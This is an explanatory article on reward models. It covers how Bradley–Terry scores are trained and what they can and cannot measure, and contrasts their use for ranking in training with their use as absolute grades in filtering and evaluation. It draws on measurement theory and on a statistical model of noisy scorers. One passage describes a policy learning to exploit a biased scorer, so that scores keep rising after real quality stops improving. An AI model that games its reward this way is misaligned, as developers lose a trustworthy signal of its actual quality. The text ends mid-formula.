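# When a reward model can rank outputs for training but cannot grade them

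## Reward models and the two uses of their scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to indicate how good the response is. The prompt might be a question for a chatbot or a caption for an image generator, and the response is the resulting text or image. Most reward models learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers then use the scores in place of human judgments, because people cannot review every response a training run produces.

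Reward modelling developed as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of what developers now call post-training, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

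Developers use a reward model's scores in two ways. They compare scores for responses to the same prompt and infer that the higher-scoring response is probably better. They also treat a score as an absolute grade, reading it by itself, against a threshold, or against scores for other prompts. A reward model can be good enough for comparing responses even if its scores are misleading as grades.

### How developers build a reward model

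*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A language model that developers have already fine-tuned to answer requests generates two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Labellers sometimes record how strongly they prefer one response, or rank four or more at once. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers convert such data into preference pairs too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes many projects in which a language model replaces the human labeller, mainly because human labour is expensive.

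A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, whose final layers predict the next word. Developers add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, r(x, y).

To connect that number to the labellers' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It sets the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

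where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then searches for network weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose a labeller preferred one explanation of why the sky is blue to another, and the network currently gives the preferred explanation 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If further training widens the difference to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the network had scored the two in the wrong order, with a difference of −1, the loss would have been 1.31. The strength of the correction is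 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.73 for a difference of −1 and only 0.05 for a difference of 3, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the network ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference.

The same recipe applies to images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists several public image reward models trained on human choices. ImageReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned on 137,000 preference samples. PickScore was trained on users' choices among more than 500,000 synthetic images, HPSv2 on 798,000 human preferences, and HPSv3, the newest on the list, on 1.5 million annotated pairs.

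Developers also use other kinds of scorers as reward models. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its caption by comparing numerical representations of the two, without using human preferences. Other reward models learn to predict the rating a person gives a single response, say from 0 to 4. A language model prompted to rate or compare responses, known as an LLM judge, can also serve as a reward model. A network trained on ratings has had some training in grading, unlike one trained only on pairs.

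### Training on the scores

The model in training is called the policy. Developers use reward scores to improve the policy in four common ways, which differ in how much of the score they use.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the least. The developer generates several responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps two, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. Shen and colleagues, for instance, generated sixteen candidate images per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The policy π then trains on these pairs with the loss

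−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the reward score replaced by the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen starting copy, π_ref. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the policy near that copy. Minimising the loss makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Once the developer has picked the two responses, training no longer uses their reward scores, so a pair that scored 9 and 1 has the same labels as a pair that scored 5.1 and 5.0.

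In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a way of using more computation when answering, since the policy's weights do not change. Rejection sampling, a related method, changes the weights by fine-tuning the policy on highly ranked responses collected from many prompts.

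Reinforcement learning uses the numerical scores directly in training. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

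Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older of the two main algorithms, compares each score with a baseline to determine whether it is high or low for the situation. The baseline comes from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the expected reward. PPO raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction and limits the size of each step. The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and computation.

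Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without that second network. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the policy answer each question many times (64 in their own training run) and used the group's average score as the baseline. In the basic version, each response's training signal is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their signals are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 12, 11, 11 and 10 produce the same signals. Shao, Wang and colleagues thought this suited reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question. GRPO still uses more than the order of the scores, since raising the top score from 2 to 6 would give the top response a larger signal and turn the middle two signals from neutral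 to negative.

### Grading with the scores

Applying a threshold is the simplest form of grading. A company might publish every automatically written answer that scores above 2 and send the rest to a human editor. Each decision compares one answer's score with a fixed number, not with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

To filter a dataset, developers pool the responses to many prompts, sort them by score, and keep a fixed share from the top. One of the pools in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which studied this operation, has 378 prompts with four responses each. Keeping the top 30 percent of those 1,512 responses leaves 454, which may include all four responses to one prompt and none to another. Developers often filter to make training data, but they are still using the scores as grades, because the filter compares responses to different prompts.

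The developer runs a policy on a set of prompts and reports the mean reward as a measure of the policy's quality, perhaps next to last month's figure.

Whether a comparison of two policies depends on absolute grades is determined by whether the policies answered the same prompts. If they did, and the same reward model scored them, anything that raises scores on a particular prompt affects both policies equally. Averaging the score differences then assumes only that a one-point gap means roughly the same thing from prompt to prompt. If the policies answered different prompts, their average scores reflect differences in the prompts as well as in the policies, so the comparison is only as good as the absolute grades.

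### What the standard benchmarks measure

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. A model that orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly has a pairwise accuracy of 80 percent, and random scores would get about 50 percent. A correctly ordered pair counts the same whether the two scores differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

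RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, made pairwise accuracy the common measure of reward models. Before it, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, where disagreement among labellers limited accuracy to about 60 to 70 percent. RewardBench's four main sections held 2,985 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Many of the pairs had a checkable reason for the choice. For example, the chosen response might contain correct code and the rejected one a bug, or, in another section, the chosen response refused a dangerous request and the rejected one complied. The reward model scored each response separately, and the example counted as a win if the chosen response scored higher.

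RewardBench 2 is harder than the original benchmark, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. In five of its six subject areas, Malik and colleagues give each prompt four responses, only one of them correct, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25 percent. The sixth area, Ties, tests the size of score differences as well as their order, but only within a single prompt. Its questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

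High scores on such benchmarks are therefore evidence that a reward model can compare responses, but very little evidence that it can grade them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt (a prompt offset) does not change pairwise accuracy but can change which responses a dataset filter keeps. A reward model could order every pair in RewardBench correctly while adding 50 points to every response to a cooking question and none to responses to legal questions.

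### A scorer that trains well and grades badly

Shen and colleagues saw the difference between the two uses in image inpainting, which means filling in a missing region of a picture. They built preference data from the scores of each of nine public reward models and found that most gave valid scores for this purpose, even though some were unreliable for evaluating the finished images. The models they judged unreliable included CLIPScore and two others that, by their description, were not trained on human preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore cannot fully explain why some scores work in training but fail in evaluation.

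A reward model can fail as a grader in several ways. Its scores for different prompts may not share a scale, so a 3 might be good for a poem but poor for a proof. Or the scores may share a scale and rank every response correctly but be uncalibrated, so nobody knows which score marks an acceptable response. The scores may also be noisy. The score for any single image may be far off, yet the model can still rank the best of sixteen above the worst, because those two tend to differ greatly in quality. Noise also inflates the top score, because a response is more likely to rank first when the error is in its favor.

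A scorer can also be biased. If it gives brighter pictures higher scores, a policy trained hard on those scores may learn to make bright pictures, and its scores will keep rising after the real quality has stopped improving. Sometimes the fault is in the test, because even a sound scorer cannot detect an improvement when the prompt set is too small or the gain from training is too slight.

Detecting these faults requires different evidence. A mismatch of scales shows up only in comparisons between prompts, whereas noise also lowers accuracy within a prompt. A bias can go undetected in both kinds of test until a policy has trained on the scores.

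## Measurement theory: what a score learned from comparisons can mean

Whether a 3 for a poem means the same as a 3 for a proof is a question about scales, and psychologists argued over such questions long before reward models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they meant different things by measurement. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations would mean.

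### Stevens's four scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied to the committee, which had used his loudness scale as its test case. He defined measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and classified scales by how far one can change the numerals without losing any information they record.

On a nominal scale the numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football players' shirts, so exchanging them one-to-one loses no information. On an ordinal scale the order matters too. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. Any increasing function, such as squaring a set of positive numbers, preserves everything an ordinal scale records.

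On an interval scale, equal differences in value represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related by x′ = ax + b, where a > 0. A rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five on either scale, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and the only harmless change is to multiply every value by a positive constant, as when converting feet to inches.

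Stevens used these harmless changes as a test. A statistic suits a scale if the conclusion drawn from it survives every change the scale allows. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 5 on two prompts, and another scores 3.5 on both. The second has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Squaring all the scores keeps them in the same order, but now the first policy has the higher mean, 13 against 12.25. If only the order of the scores means anything, neither set of means is more correct than the other, so the scores can't determine which policy is better on average.

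### Objections to the test

Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, so his rule prohibited taking their means and standard deviations. He still allowed these statistics a "pragmatic sanction" because they often led to fruitful results. He noted that the error in such a mean depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are.

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) attacks Stevens's rule with a story. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician finds that the numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. He calculates that the mean of a random sample would be this far off less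 than one time in a hundred, whatever the distribution. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added because they are only labels. The statistician replies that this makes no difference to the calculation. He concludes that someone tampered with the machine, which is sensible even though the rule forbids the calculation he used.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collected this and other objections. Some data fit none of the four types. Percentages, for instance, have fixed limits at both ends, so one cannot shift or stretch them freely. Analysts who follow the rule often reduce good data to ranks and lose information. Their main complaint is that forbidden statistics have, in a wide range of cases, given results that were scientifically meaningful and useful for decisions. They also quote Louis Guttman, a specialist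 in psychological scaling, who thought that researchers should state a loss function, the quantity they want to minimize, instead of asking what they are permitted to do with their numbers.

Lord's story is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the statistician uses the numbers to learn how biased the machine is, not to draw conclusions about the players. The numbers are nominal as names for players, but they argue that the sample mean measures the machine's bias on an interval scale. The rule would have applied if he had inferred something about the players, such as that the freshmen have less identity than the sophomores. Zand Scholten and Borsboom also describe the kind of mistake the rule guards against. If a mathematics test measures only the order of children's ability,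 boys might significantly outscore girls on the original marks but not on the squared marks, and nothing in the data favours one set of marks.

These objections don't rule out a modest version of the test, which is to check whether a particular conclusion would change if someone rewrote the numbers in another way that fits the evidence equally well. This version allows any calculation. For psychological scales, it is often hard to say which rewritings fit equally well, but it is easier for a reward model because the developer has written down a loss function, as Guttman recommended.

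### The prompt offset

Let r be any reward model and c(x) a prompt offset, which may differ from prompt to prompt. The shifted scores are

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For a preference pair, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The constant cancels, so r′ and r have the same loss on every pair and the same average loss over any dataset in which both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. This holds for every choice of c, so collecting more pairs of this kind does not help determine c. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that the constant may depend on anything the responses to a prompt have in common, as well as on the prompt itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

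Preference data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that someone has compared. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds of preferring one to the other, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of that choice's probability to the opposite choice's. A therefore scores about 1 higher than B, and B about 0.5 higher than C. If C gets 0, B gets 0.5 and A gets 1.5, but adding the same number to all three scores would fit the comparisons equally well.

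The comparison between the first and third responses tests the model. Its log-odds should be 1.5, so people should choose the first about 82 percent of the time. If they do not, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general result for a connected graph, where a path of comparisons joins any two responses. Scores that reproduce all the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop, and those scores are then unique except for a constant that can be added to all of them. Statisticians usually fix that constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026).

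A single arbitrary constant would be harmless because it would shift every score equally. But labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links a response about cooking to one about law. The graph of comparisons therefore splits into separate pieces, each with its own arbitrary constant. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined.

The usual data are even sparser than that. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing language models. Chatbot Arena scores the models themselves. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, each response is scored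 and typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses supply only N/2 comparisons. If a prompt has four responses and labellers compare them in two separate pairs, the labels do not show how the responses in one pair compare with those in the other.

The comparisons also do not determine the size of the gap between two scores. With one vote per pair and a freely adjustable score for each response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

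Each label compares two responses to the same prompt, but the network uses the same weights to score responses to every prompt. In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and response, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The loss then depends only on w · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, so the preference data don't determine its weight. A feature that differs between the responses, such as the presence of a factual error, gets its weight from pairs on many prompts, and the network applies that weight to all prompts. Scores can therefore become partly comparable across prompts, to the extent that the same features make responses good on all of them.

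A deep network mixes the two kinds of feature, so training can move the offsets as a side effect, and the loss never corrects them. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a network trained this way will predict preference probabilities accurately if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features. When both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, such a guarantee applies to score differences and does not constrain the offsets. Experiments are needed to show whether the offsets of real reward models carry useful information.

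Other kinds of data can constrain the offsets between prompts. Sun and colleagues observe that their framework allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Comparing a cooking answer with a legal answer adds a line between two pieces of the graph, which removes one free constant. Ratings of single responses constrain the offsets more directly. If training minimises the squared difference between a score and a human rating, adding a constant to one prompt's scores changes the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that such training pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating.

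### A perfect ranker that selects the wrong responses

The smallest example needs two prompts with two responses each. The human grades in the table run from 0 to 4.

| Response | Human grade | Score | Score after subtracting 5 from prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first response | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt A, second response | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B, first response | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prompt B, second response | 1 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

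The original scores order both pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 100 percent. A developer who wants the better response to each prompt will get it. But a developer who pools the four responses and keeps the two with the highest scores will keep both responses to prompt B. These are the two worst in the pool, so choosing two at random would do better on average.

Subtracting 5 from prompt B's scores reverses the selection, so the developer now keeps both responses to prompt A. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change, because the gaps are still 1 and 1.5. Subtracting some amount between 1.5 and 4 would keep one response to each prompt. All three selections are compatible with the same preference data and the same loss.

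The conclusion does not depend on averaging the human grades, which Stevens would object to if the grades are only ordinal. Both of prompt A's responses have higher grades than both of prompt B's, and they would still have higher grades after any relabelling that preserves the order.

A loss based on the ratings would have revealed the problem. The mean squared difference between the original scores and the human grades is 5.8. Adding 2 to prompt A's scores and subtracting 3 from prompt B's reduces it to 0.06, and the corrected scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 rank all four responses correctly.

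### What one point measures

Differences between scores for one prompt have a definite unit under the Bradley–Terry model. Solving its formula for the difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log [P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers y₁. One point multiplies the odds of that preference by e, or about 2.7. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88 percent agreement, and a gap of 4.6 to 99 percent. Doubling every score would change these predictions and with them the loss, so the unit is not arbitrary in the way the zero is.

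The unit of a learned score depends on how much annotators disagree. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it before choosing the response with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution with the same spread on every prompt. If the spread were twice as large for poems as for proofs, a true difference of 2 would lead 88 percent of annotators to choose the better proof but 73 percent to choose the better poem. The reward model would then learn a gap of 2 for the proofs and 1 for the poems.

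Even the relative sizes of gaps between scores depend on the shape of the assumed distribution. With a logistic distribution, a preference shared by 999 people in 1,000 implies a gap 6.9 times as large as one shared by 73 percent. In the older Thurstone model, where the differences follow a normal distribution, it is only 5 times as large. Both models put the two gaps in the same order, and a dataset with one vote per pair is hardly enough to distinguish the models.

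Agreement about which response is better is also a poor guide to how much the improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same large score gap, although the second matters far more.

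To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. One high-value pair (6.34 after normalisation) contained a full answer to a question about data structures and a response that consisted of a spreadsheet error message. A low-value pair (0.13) contained two accurate accounts of the nuclear family. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, and tested how well each model's score differences predicted payments on new pairs. The model trained on payments had 56 percent less squared error. This suggests that choice data leave out a good deal of information about strength of preference, but it doesn't show that they contain none, because the model trained on payments had the advantage of training on the quantity being tested.

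A small gap can mislead as well. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. In his model the log-odds of a choice are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a careful evaluator would find, β is the attention that the labeller gives to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the response shown first. With no default tendency, a difference of 0.5 under full attention (β = 1) and a difference of 5 under slight attention (β = 0.1) both give log-odds of 0.5, or 62 percent agreement. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error might produce the second case. The Bradley–Terry model would read it as a near tie.

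Uneven attention can even reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, labellers prefer the best response to each of the others 60 percent of the time, but they prefer the middle to the worst 88 percent of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but when all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, the best response wins 120 times and the middle one 128 times, so the model puts the middle response first.

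The three percentages fail the loop check because the log-odds for the best against the worst do not equal the sum of the other two log-odds. Xing found failures of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes, and they were too large to be sampling noise. Those votes compare language models across many prompts, so they do not show how common such failures are among responses to a single prompt.

Labellers' behaviour sometimes gives further evidence of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a labeller takes to choose, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Response times, like reward scores, are much safer to compare within a group than between groups, because some people are quick at everything and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as the choices of a single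 labeller, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices in each group. In simulations, the method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

### When two reward models rank policies alike

Reinforcement learning aims at a high average score over many prompts, so it is worth knowing exactly which changes to the scores would alter the ranking of policies. Whitfill and Slocum prove a theorem about this. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a policy π gives response y to prompt x, and define the value of the policy under a reward r as

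U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y).

Two rewards r₁ and r₂ put all possible policies in the same order exactly when there are a positive number a and a function b of the prompt such that

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x) for all x and y.

One direction follows from substituting the formula. Because a policy's probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, this gives U₁(π) = a · U₂(π) + Σₓ b(x). Σₓ b(x) is the same for every policy and a is positive, so U₁ and U₂ rank policies in the same order.

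For the other direction, suppose the two rewards order all policies alike. Then U₁ must be an increasing function of U₂, say U₁ = f(U₂). Now mix two policies, using the first one's probabilities with weight λ and the second one's with weight 1 − λ. Both values are linear in the probabilities, so the value of the mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' values, under r₁ and under r₂. If the two policies have values s and t under r₂, it follows that

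f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t).

An increasing function with this property is a straight line, f(t) = at + k, with a > 0. Hence the sum of π(y|x)[r₁(x, y) − a · r₂(x, y)] over all prompts and responses equals k for every policy. If a policy always gives response y to some prompt x, and we change it only so that it always gives y′ to that prompt instead, the sum is still k, so r₁ − a · r₂ must have the same value for y and y′. This value is therefore the same for every response to x, and it is b(x).

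Under the theorem, each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share one unit. In the two-prompt example, suppose one policy gives the better response to prompt A and the worse response to prompt B, and another policy does the opposite. Under the original scores, the first policy totals 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 and the second 1 + 5 = 6. Subtracting 5 from prompt B's scores lowers both totals by 5, so the second policy stays half a point ahead. Halving prompt B's scores instead gives totals of 3.75 and 3.5, which puts the first policy ahead even though every pair is still in the right order.

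The two policies tie at 5 on the human grades. The second policy leads by half a point on the original scores only because labellers would agree more often about prompt B, where the gap is 1.5 points, than about prompt A, where it is 1. If the developer cares about something other than agreement, that lead means nothing. Whitfill and Slocum use this dependence on the unit to prove that no algorithm given only the order within pairs can always find the most preferred model.

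The size of a also matters when training penalizes drift from the starting model. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of policies by average reward unchanged but halves the relative weight of the penalty, so a different policy may be best once the penalty is included. Adding b(x) does not change which policy is best.

### What each use requires

The same reasoning shows what each common use of a reward model requires. The last column of the table lists changes to the scores that cannot affect the result. In that column, a is a positive constant, and a(x) is a positive function that may vary with the prompt.

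| Use | What the scores must get right | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, choosing pairs for DPO, counting how often one policy beats another | Order within each prompt | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
| GRPO with normalised scores | Relative sizes of the differences within each prompt | a(x) · r + b(x) |
| Comparing the mean reward of two policies on the same prompts | Differences, in a unit common to all prompts | a · r + b(x) |
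| Keeping the top share of a pool of responses to many prompts | Order across all prompts | One increasing function for all prompts |
| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | Which side of a fixed point each response falls on | One increasing function that leaves the threshold in place |

The prompt offset is harmless in the first three rows but can change the result in the last two. A model trained only on preference pairs can therefore be adequate for reinforcement learning but unreliable as a filter.

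The requirements cannot be ordered from weakest to strongest as Stevens's four scales can. Filtering needs an order that holds across prompts but no unit, whereas comparing two policies' mean rewards needs a common unit but no common zero. Bradley–Terry scores as a whole do not fit any of Stevens's types either. Within a prompt they behave like an interval scale if the model's assumptions hold, but between prompts the training data do not guarantee even their order. This supports Velleman and Wilkinson's complaint about the four types, although the argument relies on Stevens's own test.

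GRPO requires little of the scores because it subtracts each group's mean, which removes the zero, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the unit. Dividing prevents prompts whose scores happen to have a large unit from having too much influence on training. It also discards any real information about how much the choice of response matters, so a group in which one response has a trivial flaw can change the policy as much as a group in which one response has a dangerous error. A version that subtracts the mean but does not divide keeps that information, but it requires scores to have the same unit across all prompts.

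A threshold demands the most of a score, because even a perfect order across prompts does not show where acceptable responses begin. That point has to be found with outside evidence, such as human grades, and has to stay the same when the prompts change. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings. On the other half, the thresholds kept between 26 and 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, a later collection, they kept between 46 and 60 percent for five of the six models. The responses in HelpSteer2 came from different sources and may have been better, so the increase is not necessarily a fault in the scores, but a developer could not tell without new human grades.

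## Selection and noise: why a weak ranker picks good pairs and overrates its picks

Putting every prompt's scores on one scale would remove the prompt offsets, but many scores would still be poor grades because each one contains error. This error matters much less when a developer scores many responses to one prompt and keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A simple statistical model shows how large the difference can be.

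### A scorer with a correlation of 0.3

Consider all the responses a policy might give to one prompt. Let q be a response's true quality and s its score, both in standard deviations from their means for that prompt. Suppose q and s are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) e,

where e is a standard normal error independent of s. The prompt offset plays no part, because s is a distance from the prompt's own mean.

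A realistic value of ρ is 0.3. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to judge four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the reference labels.

Such a score is almost useless as a grade. The two terms in the formula are independent, so the score accounts for ρ² of the variance in quality, or 9 percent. Without the score, the 95 percent range for q is −1.96 to 1.96. With it, the range is centred on 0.3s and extends 1.96 × √0.91 = 1.87 in each direction, only 4.6 percent narrower. For a response that scores one standard deviation above average, the range is −1.57 to 2.17.

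The score does a little better at comparing two random responses. The differences Δq and Δs also have correlation ρ, and the score orders the pair correctly when they have the same sign. After rescaling, Δq is ρ times Δs plus √(1 − ρ²) times an independent error. If we plot Δs and that error as the coordinates of a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The directions in which Δq and Δs share a sign fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin ρ. Dividing their total angle by 2π gives

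pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is about 60 percent for ρ = 0.3. Four labels in ten would be wrong.

Suppose the policy writes sixteen responses, the number of candidates Shen and colleagues used for inpainting, and we pair the top-scoring one with the bottom-scoring one. The largest of sixteen standard normal draws averages 1.77 and the smallest −1.77, so the two scores differ by 3.53 on average. The expected difference in quality is 0.3 times that, or 1.06 standard deviations. The errors of the two responses give this difference a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.91) = 1.35, so the probability that the top response is better is about Φ(1.06/1.35), or 78 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Allowing for variation in the score gap changes this by less than half a percentage point.

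The table gives averages for ρ = 0.3, in standard deviations within a prompt.

| Candidates | Score of top response | True quality of top response | Quality gap, top minus bottom | Chance that top is truly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 87% |

A perfect ranker choosing among sixteen responses would gain 1.77 standard deviations of quality, and this one gains 0.53. The ratio of the two gains is ρ for any number of candidates. Landesberg derives the same result and separately reports results for five LLM judges on a shared set of 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations were 0.23, 0.27, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.70, and they captured 19, 24, 48, 44 and 69 percent, respectively, of the possible gain from choosing among four responses, which is close to what the formula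 predicts.

### Independent errors cancel, shared biases add up

A dataset with 22 percent of its labels wrong can still train a policy well, because training adds up corrections from many pairs. Suppose each pair is a vote on whether the policy should do more of something, such as checking its arithmetic, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. After N pairs, the right votes lead by N(2p − 1) on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(Np(1 − p)), so if p is above 0.5, the lead grows faster than its uncertainty. If p is 0.6, the lead is 20 ± 10 after 100 pairs and 2,000 ± 98 after 10,000.

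With top-and-bottom pairs, p is 0.78, and 100 pairs give a lead of 56 ± 8. An equally clear result would take about 1,100 random pairs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how label errors affect the training of reward models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. In one version, the label always favoured the response that the large model scored higher. In the other, they drew each label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability, which reversed 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels. They then selected responses with the small models and recorded the largest gain in the large model's score. In both versions, this gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained about 99 percent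 of the variation with clean labels and 95 percent with noisy ones. They suspect that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out.

A trained reward model's errors are not coin tosses, however. It gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors cancel only if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. Suppose the score also depends on length L, which is unrelated to quality within a prompt:

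s = 0.3q + 0.3L + 0.91u,

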